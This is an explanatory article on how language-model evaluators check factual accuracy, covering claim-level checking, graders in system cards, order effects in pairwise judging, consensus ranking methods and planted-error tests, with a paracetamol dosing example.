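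An evaluator's instructions should define an error's severity by the harm it could cause, not by how central the claim is to the question. If someone asks only whether paracetamol lowers a fever, the maximum daily dose is supplementary, but an error in it is the one most likely to hurt them.

### Graders in system cards

AI companies use similar methods to measure how often their own models make mistakes, and they publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's testing and safeguards. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a grading model with web access looked for factual errors in answers to three sets of difficult prompts. One set resembled fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, another came from conversations in which users had reported errors, and the last covered medicine, law and finance. The card reports the share of claims with an error and the share of answers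 with at least one. The second measure is strict, but it counts trivial and dangerous mistakes equally.

The two figures can tell very different stories. In its card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, OpenAI reported that the model's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often. The reason was that GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. If each of n claims has the same independent chance e of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

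1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, an answer with ten claims and a 5 percent error rate per claim has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. If the error rate falls to 4 percent but the number of claims rises to 13, that chance is 41 percent.

OpenAI measured those changes on conversations in which users had reported errors by its earlier models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that this should give any new model a small advantage, because the test consists of cases where older models failed. OpenAI warns that these conversations do not represent ordinary use.

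OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses conversations in which users reported errors. It measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. The second check is easier for an evaluator because the user has already identified the mistake, so the evaluator does not need a complete list of claims. The sections on factual errors in these three cards do not report how often the grader agreed with human checkers or how it extracted claims, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a change between models comes from the grader.

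According to a third-party summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test that scores whole answers instead of splitting them into claims. The model answered hard factual questions without web access, and each answer counted as correct, incorrect or unsure. The main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, so wrong guesses lower it. On one set of questions, the model was right 60.1 percent of the time and unsure 12.9 percent, which leaves 27 percent wrong and a net score of about 33. This method works well for questions with one short answer, but it could not show which of eight statements about paracetamol was false.

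### How often evaluators agree with human checkers

Checking claims by hand is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, which would come to about $60 for an answer with eight claims. Several research groups have instead had people check a sample and compared those people's verdicts with a model's.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from FActScore's data. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, agreed with one student on 76.5 percent of the claims and with the other on 77 percent, about as often as the students agreed with each other (73 percent). Because the students disagreed on more than a quarter of the claims, the model's agreement with either of them is weak evidence that its labels are correct.

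The audit by Amatya and colleagues is more informative because it separates wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. VeriScore agreed with the annotators' consensus on 84 percent of the audited claims. Among claims on which both annotators had independently reached the same verdict, 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65 percent of its rejections were. An automatic rejection is therefore a reason to recheck a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is false.

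*CAAFC* (2026) reports much higher agreement. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.946 between several language models and the majority of three human annotators. But the comparison used labels on which the models were unanimous, and the annotators judged each claim from one of two pieces of evidence already chosen for them. These cases were probably easier than those in which an evaluator has to find its own evidence.

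### Claim checking against a single overall judgement

Gharsallah and colleagues at EURECOM, a French research institute, tested whether checking each claim in an answer tracks a gradual increase in errors better than giving the whole answer one score. They posted their study in September 2026, but the experiments date from 2025. They took 100 questions from Google searches, with answers drawn from Wikipedia, and made five versions of each answer. The first was an accurate paraphrase, and each later version added errors to the one before it.

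One example began with an accurate account of American Independence Day. The first altered version changed the date from July 4 to August 5, and the next also changed the year from 1776 to 1781. Further changes turned the federal holiday into "an unofficial event" and, in the last version, British rule into Spanish rule.

Six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used the correct answer as a reference and gave each answer a single overall score. The claim-based methods split the answer and the reference into claims and compared those claims. One was RAGAS, a widely used set of evaluation tools, running on GPT-4o-mini. The others used an open-weight model to split the text and a small entailment model to identify which claims matched.

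Each method's scores should fall as the damage increases, so the ideal correlation is −1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall correlation measures only whether they put the versions in the right order.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Overall judgement | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
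| Overall judgement | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Overall judgement | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Overall judgement | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Overall judgement | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Claim-based, RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim-based, with entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim-based, with entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

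All three claim-based methods did better than all six overall judgements. Most of the comparisons involve different models, but Llama 3.3 70B appears in both groups, which makes it the most useful case. Its Pearson correlation strengthened from −0.74 to −0.83 and its Kendall correlation from −0.86 to −0.94. In the claim-based version, however, Llama only split the text and the entailment model gave the verdicts, so the improvement could have come from the splitting or from the specialised model.

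The design of the test also favours methods that count claims. Each level of damage changes more of the facts, and RAGAS measures roughly what share still match. Its average score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the 20 percent of facts that the most damaged version was meant to keep. The results are good evidence that claim checking tracks how many facts are wrong, but they don't show whether it tracks how much harm those errors could do. In the paracetamol example, claim checking would place Answer B near the top.

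Gharsallah and colleagues also did not thoroughly test newer models that reason before answering, which might give better overall judgements. They did not test text that adds no facts, either. Earlier research they cite found that adding empty sentences can raise the scores that small entailment models such as MiniCheck give, while prompted general-purpose language models are less affected.

### What claim verdicts miss

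Checking each claim in an answer does not detect omissions, and the combined F1 score can hide them. Removing Answer A's warnings about cold remedies and about getting help after an overdose leaves its precision at 1 but lowers its F1 from 0.89 to 0.75 because the answer has fewer claims. Adding two trivial facts, such as that pharmacies sell paracetamol and that it comes in tablets, then raises F1 back to 0.89, even though both warnings are still missing.

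Comparing the answer with a reference, as RAGAS does, can reveal missing claims if the reference contains them. But the evaluator may also penalise good answers that select different facts, as it did with news summaries in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. A narrower check is to use a short list of points that every safe answer must include. For this question, the list would contain the daily maximum, the warning about other products and what to do after an overdose.

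True claims can also mislead in combination. Suppose an answer says that the usual adult dose is up to 1 gram and that doses should be at least four hours apart, but leaves out the daily maximum. Both claims are true, but a reader could reasonably conclude that six 1-gram doses a day are safe. An evaluator that checks only the separate claims would miss that conclusion. It could add likely conclusions to its list and check them too, but it would first have to identify them.

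A rewrite can also fail by keeping a claim but dropping the doubt attached to it. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, calls this "factwashing" and studies it in the memories that AI assistants store from conversations. In one example, a user says "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the system stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026". A later program might then give Alice access to something she should not see. Kwon argues that such a memory would pass ordinary factuality scoring because the basic claim is still there.

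Asking a model directly whether a rewrite is misleading does not reliably catch the ones that are. Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the source text and the stored memory for 44 real cases and asked whether the memory would mislead someone who read it later. A human labeller had flagged 20 of the memories as misleading. Haiku flagged six of those and none of the other 24. The larger Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten of the 20. The models' explanations for passing misleading memories often mentioned that the "core fact" was still there.

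Kwon also built a program that compares the two texts for missing hedges, sources, negations, conditions and dates, mostly using lists of words. It caught 19 of the same 20 cases, though about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. But on 46 cases written to include unusual phrasing, Haiku did better, catching 24 of 26 bad memories while the program caught 15. Word lists work well for negation, because English has few common ways of saying "not", but they work less well for doubt, which people can express in many ways.

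These samples are small, and Kwon, who wrote the paper, was the only labeller. When Kwon relabelled 40 memories from a separate set based on business emails, 28 got the same label as before. The failure is also much more common in some settings than others. It accounted for 11 of 20 bad memories from conversations constructed to include hearsay, but only 2 of 29 from the emails, where nearly all the rest contained invented or wrongly inferred claims.

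Asking a narrower question may work better than asking whether a text is misleading. Kwon showed Haiku one sentence at a time, asked whether the sentence expressed doubt or named a source, and required Haiku to quote the words that did so. Haiku found 79 percent of hedges and 60 percent of attributions, compared with 62 and 45 percent for the word lists, with about the same precision. An evaluator could ask these questions about the source and the answer separately, and a program could then flag any doubt or attribution missing from the answer. Kwon measured these gains on isolated sentences, so it is still unknown how many misleading rewrites this method would catch in practice.

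## Asking the evaluator to compare answers

Claim checking examines one answer at a time. When a developer has several answers to the same question, an evaluator can also read them together and pick the most reliable. A single comparison takes little compute, but the result can depend on the question's wording in the prompt and on which answer comes first.

### Writing the comparison prompt

Thurstone's first requirement, that judges know what they are comparing, applies to language models too. An evaluator that has to say which paracetamol answer is "better" may weigh Answer B's confident style against Answer A's correct limit. A prompt that names one criterion, factual reliability, leaves less room for this:

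> Below are a medicines leaflet and two answers to the same question. Which answer is more factually reliable? Reject an answer that contains a material factual error, however well written it is. Ignore length and tone. Explain briefly, then reply "A", "B" or "equal".

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses two instructions of this sort. Under the "strict" version, any material factual error is grounds for rejecting an answer. The "evidence-first" version requires the evaluator to check factual support before choosing.

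The prompt can be short. Liu and colleagues compared a short prompt, containing a request to pick the better output and a few rules against bias, with the longer prompts of three popular benchmarks. Across 25 open models, the short prompt matched human choices on an average of 66 percent of pairs, and the longer ones on 59 to 65 percent. With GPT-4o, the short prompt matched 86 percent overall and the longer ones 81 to 83 percent, although the longer prompts did better on MT-Bench questions.

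Letting the model reason before it answers can make its verdicts more consistent and accurate. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small Qwen 3 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places 91 percent of the time, up from 83 percent. Its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons rose from 60 to 79 percent. Reasoning less than doubled the computation.

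### How often the order changes the verdict

To detect an order effect, a developer runs each pair twice, once with Answer A first and once with Answer B first. If the evaluator picks the answer shown first both times, or the answer shown second both times, the order determined the verdict.

Measurements of how often this happens vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) showed 16 models each pair of answers in both orders, using MT-Bench's human-preference pairs and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used chatbot answers that contained advertising and let evaluators declare a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four models choose between summaries of *Guardian* science articles, adjusted to nearly equal length. *JEV-as-a-Judge*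 (2026) covers 18 evaluators, including the recent Claude Sonnet 5.

| Study | Evaluators | Material | Pairs whose verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 16 models | MT-Bench | 9% (median) |
| Norman and colleagues | The same 16 models | JudgeBench | 17% (median) |
| *LLMAdBench* | 8 models | Answers containing advertising | 31% (mean) |
| Zarei and colleagues | 4 models | Summaries of similar length | 24% to 53% |
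| *JEV-as-a-Judge* | Claude Sonnet 5 | RewardBench and JudgeBench | 6% |

The difficulty of the pairs probably explains part of this variation. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 13 percent of MT-Bench pairs but 38 percent of the harder JudgeBench pairs, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), models compared school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96 percent of the pairs that teachers had placed furthest apart, but only 66 percent of the closest pairs.

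Answers A and B differ in only one number, but one is much safer than the other. An evaluator that doesn't know the correct limit could find it almost impossible to tell which is better, and its choice might then depend on the order in which it sees them.

Evaluators differ in whether they favour the first or second answer, and the layout of the prompt can reverse a model's preference, so knowing that preference is not enough to correct for it. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on summaries, the model favoured the second summary in 794 of 908 cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference. Zarei and colleagues tested the effect of layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was first in both orders on 52 percent of pairs, and whichever was second on 1 percent. When the article came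 last, those figures were 7 and 26 percent. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the evaluator favoured the summary next to the article.

Running the same prompt again does not reveal an order effect, because the evaluator can make the same mistake each time. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 models tested for it, yet it repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly.

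### When the two orders disagree

A verdict that changes with the order of the answers is unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports results for four evaluators on JudgeBench. Their first verdict was correct on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs where it stayed the same after the order changed, but on only 47 to 51 percent of the pairs where it flipped, which is about the rate expected by chance.

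The usual rule is to record a disagreement as a tie. Such a tie means that the evaluator could not separate the answers, which doesn't show that they are equally accurate. If the answers give different doses, the developer still needs to find out which is right, for instance by checking the doses against the leaflet.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, propose adding up the evaluator's probabilities from both orders instead. Suppose that with Answer A first, the evaluator gives A a 70 percent chance of being better, B 20 percent and a tie 10 percent. With B first, it gives A 40 percent, B 50 percent and a tie 10 percent. The two verdicts conflict, but the totals are 110 for A, 70 for B and 20 for a tie, so A wins. With Llama-3.1-70B as the evaluator, the method reduced the share of answer groups with contradictory verdicts from 15.2 to 4.4 percent. It needs access to the model's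 probabilities, which most of the companies in the study by Norman and colleagues did not provide.

A developer who uses several evaluators can set an agreement threshold. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Braun and Forell, 2026) describes thresholds from a simple majority to unanimity. At 75 percent, for example, an answer wins if at least three quarters of the evaluators prefer it, and otherwise the comparison counts as a draw. Higher thresholds make wins more certain but produce more draws.

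Judging a pair in both orders does more to identify doubtful verdicts than to correct them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that, after correcting for the number of evaluators tested, averaging the two orders significantly improved the accuracy of only one of the 18, Gemini 3 Flash, which gained 6.1 points on a set of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy barely changed, from 90.7 to 90.8 percent, but its confidence better distinguished its correct verdicts from its errors, rising from 0.840 to 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

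### Allowing ties in the prompt

Zarei and colleagues found that letting an evaluator answer "equal", with no other change, often increased disagreement between its verdicts when the two answers were shown in opposite orders. When they asked for an overall preference, this happened in six of eight settings. The option seems sensible because an evaluator that has to choose a winner may fall back on the order when it sees no real difference. GPT-5-mini's disagreement rose from 27 to 39 percent in one layout, largely because it called many pairs equal in one order but not in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet its disagreement rose from 53 to 70 percent in the same layout.

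The tie option worked better when the evaluator judged one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis of the summaries before comparing them. Together, the analysis and the tie option cut disagreement by 44 to 65 percent in all eight settings, compared with judging each criterion without either.

Much of this stability came from ties. The evaluators called the summaries equal in both orders on 51 to 67 percent of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29 percent. No people judged these pairs, so it is unclear how many of the ties were right. Someone looking for factual errors should report how often the evaluator picks a consistent winner, because an evaluator that called every pair equal would be perfectly stable but would never find the 6-gram mistake.

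### PCFJudge, a comparison method for factual errors

PCFJudge applies these ideas to sets of several answers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, published it in March 2026. It is a form of listwise comparison. The prompt tells the evaluator to rank the answers by factual reliability instead of general helpfulness, and to return five things for each one:

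- a score from 0 to 100
- a short explanation
- a flag for a major factual error
- a flag for "hallucinated specificity", meaning precise details without support
- a flag for "calibrated uncertainty", meaning appropriate caution that doesn't amount to evasion

The method runs this prompt seven times on the same answers, each time in a different order. It then matches the results to the original answers and combines them:

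Consensus score = 0.50 × mean score + 0.25 × rank points + 0.20 × top share + 0.05 × caution share

In each run, an answer ranked r among n answers earns 100 × (n − r)/(n − 1) rank points, so the best gets 100 and the worst gets 0. The formula averages these points over all the runs. The top share is the percentage of runs in which the answer had the highest score, with credit split between tied answers. The caution share is the percentage of runs in which the evaluator flagged the answer for calibrated uncertainty.

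The two error flags are meant to make the evaluator consider those faults when it sets the score, but they are not part of the formula. When Huang and colleagues also subtracted points for them afterwards, the method tended to penalize cautious but incomplete answers too heavily.

An invented example with three orders instead of seven shows the effect. Answer C is a shorter reply that expresses uncertainty about the daily maximum and refers the reader to the leaflet.

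| Answer | Scores in the three runs | Mean score | Rank points | Top share | Caution share | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 86, 92, 89 | 89 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 78.7 |
| B, wrong daily maximum | 90, 80, 85 | 85 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 65.8 |
| C, cautious | 70, 74, 72 | 72 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 41.0 |

A developer who ran only the first order would have chosen Answer B. Across all three orders, A wins clearly.

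Huang and colleagues tested PCFJudge on 300 items from the factuality section of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Each item has four answers, and top-1 accuracy is the share of items for which the evaluator ranks the correct answer first. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 86.00 percent when the answers were shown in a single order to 91.33 percent with PCFJudge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 86.33 to 89.67 percent. With PCFJudge, GPT-5.4 changed 21 wrong choices to right ones and 5 right choices to wrong ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's corresponding counts were 17 and 7, which are weaker evidence of an improvement.

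Those headline results took 21 calls per item because the researchers ran the seven-order procedure three times and averaged the results. A single run reached 89.33 percent with GPT-5.4 and 88.00 percent with Claude, so a developer who makes only seven calls should expect a smaller gain. With three orders, GPT-5.4 also reached 89.33 percent, while Claude reached 87.00 percent.

The best evidence that shuffling matters comes from a control in which the evaluator saw the answers in the same order each time. Seven repeats left GPT-5.4 at 86.00 percent and moved Claude only to 86.67. Three or five repeats gave no steady gain either. Jayarao and colleagues also found little benefit from repetition. Combining three attempts by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without reasoning raised its accuracy by less than 2 points on every type of task.

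The exact weights in the formula matter much less. With both models, using only the mean scores, only the ranks or only the top shares still beat using a single order. In an early test, having the model choose again among the leading answers did worse than the plain consensus.

Shuffling helps when the evaluator usually picks the best answer but sometimes misses it because of the order. If it picks the best answer in 70 percent of orders, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over seven orders would be wrong about 13 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. Real errors are not independent, because every run uses the same model and the same answers. An evaluator that wrongly treats 6 grams as the daily maximum will choose Answer B in every order, so the consensus will be unanimous. PCFJudge consults no outside evidence, so it cannot correct the error.

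Huang and colleagues also tried a version for pairs of answers, which improved accuracy by about 3 points on samples of 100 JudgeBench pairs. But that version had the model answer the question itself before it could overturn a verdict, so shuffling may not explain the whole gain.

### From verdicts to a ranking

PCFJudge produces a ranking directly, but a developer who compares answers in separate pairs has to build one from the results. The simplest way is to count how many others each answer beats. This gives the same result as a Borda count, a voting method in which the first of n candidates gets n − 1 points, the next gets n − 2, and the last gets none. But if answers aren't all compared with the same opponents, one compared only with weak answers will seem better than it is.

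The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, allows for the strength of the opponents. As Brocai and Becker set it out, each answer i has a strength θᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A computer program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded verdicts. The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 trials (odds of 4 to 1) and B beats C in 7 of 10 (odds of 7 to 3). The model multiplies these odds and predicts that A would beat C with odds of 28 to 3, or about 90 percent of the time.

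Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale. Braun and Forell give the formulas:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

New rating = old rating + k × (S − E)

Here E is the expected result and S is the actual one, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The constant k sets how far one result can move a rating. If two answers start at 1000 and k is 32, the winner goes to 1016 and the loser to 984. A gap of 100 points means the stronger answer should win about 64 percent of the time, and a gap of 200 about 76 percent. Braun and Forell suggest treating gaps below 50 points as practical ties.

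Because Elo updates after each comparison, the final ratings depend on the order of the results. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), which ranked language models by their jokes, dealt with this by averaging the Elo ratings over ten random orders. It used Bradley–Terry for its main ranking because that method fits all the results at once. There is little reason to prefer Elo for a fixed set of answers, since their quality doesn't change during the evaluation.

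Neither method removes order effects by itself. *OSCAR* (2026) adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each evaluator's preference for a position. Without that term, a position preference can look like an inability to tell good answers from bad. In one calculation, the fit without the term gave a sensitivity to quality of 0.528 for an evaluator whose true sensitivity was 1, and including the term recovered the correct value.

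An evaluator whose verdicts often change with the order of the answers can still rank texts about as well as a more consistent one. In Brocai and Becker's test on school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22 percent of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78 percent. Yet their final rankings had nearly equal correlations with the teachers' ranking, 0.68 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano. Errors on pairs close in quality tend to cancel out and move texts only a short way in the ranking, while errors on pairs far apart in quality distort it more.

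Brocai and Becker conclude that overall flip rates are a poor way to choose an evaluator. Their conclusion is convincing for ranking many texts, but much less so for choosing one safe answer. If an evaluator swapped the top two of ten answers about a dose, the correlation would hardly change, but the reader would get the wrong dose.

### Cycles

An evaluator's verdicts sometimes form a cycle, in which answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any ranking of the three answers then contradicts at least one verdict. If the verdicts were made by tossing a coin, a quarter of all groups of three answers would form a cycle.

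Language models produce far fewer cycles, though the rates vary. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare news summaries for coherence and found cycles in 0.8 to 4.1 percent of groups of three. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that when an evaluator called JEV compared every pair among 80 responses, 639 of the 82,160 possible groups of three (0.8 percent) formed cycles.

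An evaluator whose verdicts rarely form cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) can still produce many for a particular article. Gupta and Kumar compared eight summaries of each article, which makes 56 groups of three. Between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle, depending on the evaluator, and for one article almost a third of the groups were cycles. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not consistently bring the ranking closer to human judgments. Gupta and Kumar suggest using cycles to identify articles that a person should review.

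Cycles are rarer among verdicts that stay the same when the order of the answers is reversed. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7 percent of groups with three such stable verdicts, but fewer than half of all groups had three. Most of the remaining contradictions involve ties. An evaluator may call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. This needn't be a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. In the study by Brocai and Becker, the rate of strict cycles rounded to 0.0 percent for every model, while this pattern of ties appeared in 4 to 29 percent of groups.

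A developer can count cycles without running any more comparisons. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from classical statistics. If n answers have all met each other without ties, and answer i has won sᵢ times, then

Number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 over all answers

Four answers with 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins have 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. The cycle is among the three answers with one win each, so the best answer is still clear. Four answers with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins have two cycles, the most possible for four answers, and the winner depends on how the developer breaks the tie.

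An evaluator can produce few cycles and still be inaccurate. For example, one that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues also warn that an evaluator can be consistent within one run and give a different ranking in the next. They had three models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run, so they recommend measuring both cycles and changes between runs.

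### The number of comparisons

Comparing every pair of answers takes much more compute than scoring each answer separately, and running each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. The prompts are also longer because each contains at least two answers. The table counts an answer each time it appears in a prompt.

| Method for ten answers | Calls | Answers read |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item scoring | 10 | 10 |
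| Every pair, one order | 45 | 90 |
| Every pair, both orders | 90 | 180 |
| Listwise, seven orders | 7 | 70 |
| Knockout, both orders | 18 | 36 |
| Three rounds of five pairs, both orders | 30 | 60 |

The listwise method needs only one prompt, but Huang and colleagues tested it on sets of four answers, and ten long answers may be harder to judge together. A knockout finds a winner among ten answers in only nine comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

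The three-round schedule resembles a Swiss tournament in chess, where players meet opponents with similar results. Ajayi and Mitra used such a system to choose which models' jokes to compare, avoiding repeats and giving priority to closely ranked models that had been compared too rarely. With nine models, three rounds take about 14 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair takes 36, and they report that the shorter schedules largely preserved the full ranking. But they were ranking models over hundreds of prompts, so a bad verdict on one joke could average out, which a developer choosing among ten answers to a single question can't rely on.

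Other methods decide what to compare as the results come in. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026), which deals with search results, argues that ordinary sorting wastes calls by treating every comparison as equally informative. Its methods first discard unlikely candidates with a keyword search, which takes little compute, then use a fixed number of calls to compare candidates whose order is still uncertain. The method in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also chooses the prompts, because some show the difference between two models faster than others. It can stop comparing a pair as soon as a statistical test shows that the evidence is strong enough.

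That method then sorts the models using the results. It needs fewer comparisons because it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A would beat C. A developer who relies on this assumption may never compare A with C directly, and so may not discover that C beats A.

Some pairs may also not need a second comparison with the answers in the opposite order. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, a simple predictor trained on an evaluator's internal activity just before its first verdict predicted flips better than information such as which answer the model had chosen. This requires access to the model's internals. The evaluator's stated probability is easier to use, and it worked well for JEV. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the verdict changed on 37 percent of pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability below 0.5, but on none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 0.95.

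The same rule would be less safe with Claude Sonnet 5. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that 18 of the model's 111 flips occurred when its confidence in the first verdict was at least 0.9. A developer should therefore run both orders on a sample before deciding which pairs don't need the second call.

### Why the best answer may still be false

The top answer in a full ranking may still be false, just as the winner of a single comparison may be. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every answer's strength changes none of its predictions. A set of ten accurate answers could get exactly the same strengths as a set of ten dangerous ones.

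If three answers give the daily maximum for paracetamol as 5, 6 and 8 grams, a good evaluator might rank the 5-gram answer first whatever order the answers are presented in, with no ties or cycles. Before showing that answer to anyone, the developer has to check its claims against the medicine's leaflet and be prepared to reject all three.

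## What comparison detects that single scores miss

Comparing answers can expose mistakes that separate scores hide, although winning a comparison doesn't prove an answer true. For example, answers A and B got equal scores even though they give conflicting daily limits for paracetamol. To test whether evaluators notice such conflicts, researchers insert mistakes, called planted errors, into a good answer. The evaluator then either scores the good and damaged versions separately or compares them.

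### Planted factual errors

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, collected GPT-4-Turbo's answers to 500 prompts and had the same model alter them in specified ways. People checked every altered version and kept 2,400. Of these, 483 had factual errors: a wrong number (such as 1887 for 1987), a wrong name, a reversed statement, an added falsehood or a missing important fact. Another 516 had harmless edits, mostly rewording, that should not have affected the verdict. The rest had faults in areas such as grammar, reasoning or following instructions.

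GPT-4-Turbo then acted as the evaluator, using eleven different prompts. For comparisons, it saw each pair in both orders.

| Format | What the prompt asked for | Factual errors missed | Harmless edits that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Score only | 67% | 17% |
| Single score | Explanation and score | 54% | 29% |
| Single score | The same, with a scoring guide | 73% | 4% |
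| Single score | The same, on a named criterion | 74% | 4% |
| Single score | Named criterion and scoring guide | 76% | 3% |
| Comparison | Choice only | 52% | 7% |
| Comparison | Explanation and choice | 46% | 26% |
| Comparison | The same, with detailed rules | 63% | 26% |
| Comparison | The same, on a named criterion | 44% | 29% |
| Comparison | Named criterion and detailed rules | 42% | 28% |
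| Single score with reference | Explanation and score | 11% | 37% |

The far better result in the last row, 11 percent, comes from a more lenient test. Without a reference, an evaluator giving single scores missed an error if it scored the good and damaged answers the same. An evaluator comparing the two answers missed the error if it didn't choose the good one, so a tie counted as a miss. With a reference, the evaluator missed the error only if it gave the damaged answer full marks, so one that never gave full marks would have caught every error. Llama 3 70B came close to never giving them. It gave full marks to only 1 percent of the answers with factual errors, but also to only 13 percent of those with harmless edits.

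The harmless edits also allow a fairer test of comparison against scoring, because an evaluator that reacts to every change will catch more errors without being better at recognising them. When GPT-4-Turbo gave no explanation, its miss rate for factual errors was 15 percentage points lower with comparison than with scoring, and it reacted to fewer harmless edits. The best single-score prompt and the comparison on a named criterion both reacted to 29 percent of harmless edits, but the comparison's miss rate was 10 points lower. An advantage of 10 to 15 points is a reasonable estimate for this model. The gap between the worst single-score prompt, which missed 76 percent of errors, and the best comparison, which missed 42 percent, would greatly exaggerate the advantage.

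Two other models also missed fewer factual errors when comparing answers than when scoring them one at a time. A Gemini model missed 58 percent instead of 73 percent, and Llama 3 70B missed 69 percent instead of 95 percent. But both also reacted to more harmless edits, so they may have improved partly because they were more likely to treat any difference as a fault.

When the prompt named hallucination as the criterion, GPT-4-Turbo missed more factual errors with single scores (74 percent, up from 54 percent) but slightly fewer in comparisons. A coarse scale may be part of the reason. The prompts with a scoring guide allowed only three scores, and one wrong number may seem too minor to lower an answer's score by a third of the scale. Widening the scale to five points helped slightly.

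Sometimes the evaluator's explanation mentioned an error that its score did not reflect. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked the explanations in cases where an answer with a planted error received the same score as the original. Most of these explanations did not mention the error, so reading them would have recovered only a small part of what the scores missed.

These results are from 2024, and GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, but the design is still useful, particularly the harmless edits. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) uses a related design for medicine. It pairs each clinical note containing a planted error with a correct note about the same case, and gives 15 models one note at a time. One of its measures counts a pair as a success only if the model judges both notes correctly, so a model that flags every note gets no credit.

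### How often separate scores tie

Much of the advantage of comparison comes from breaking ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg had GPT-5 evaluate 7,000 pairs of answers to questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site for trying out language models. GPT-5 gave each answer its own score from 0 to 100, then compared the two answers. Landesberg checked the verdicts against a stored rating of each answer's general quality, so the study does not measure how well GPT-5 found false statements.

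| Measure | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the ratings when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Tie-adjusted accuracy | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

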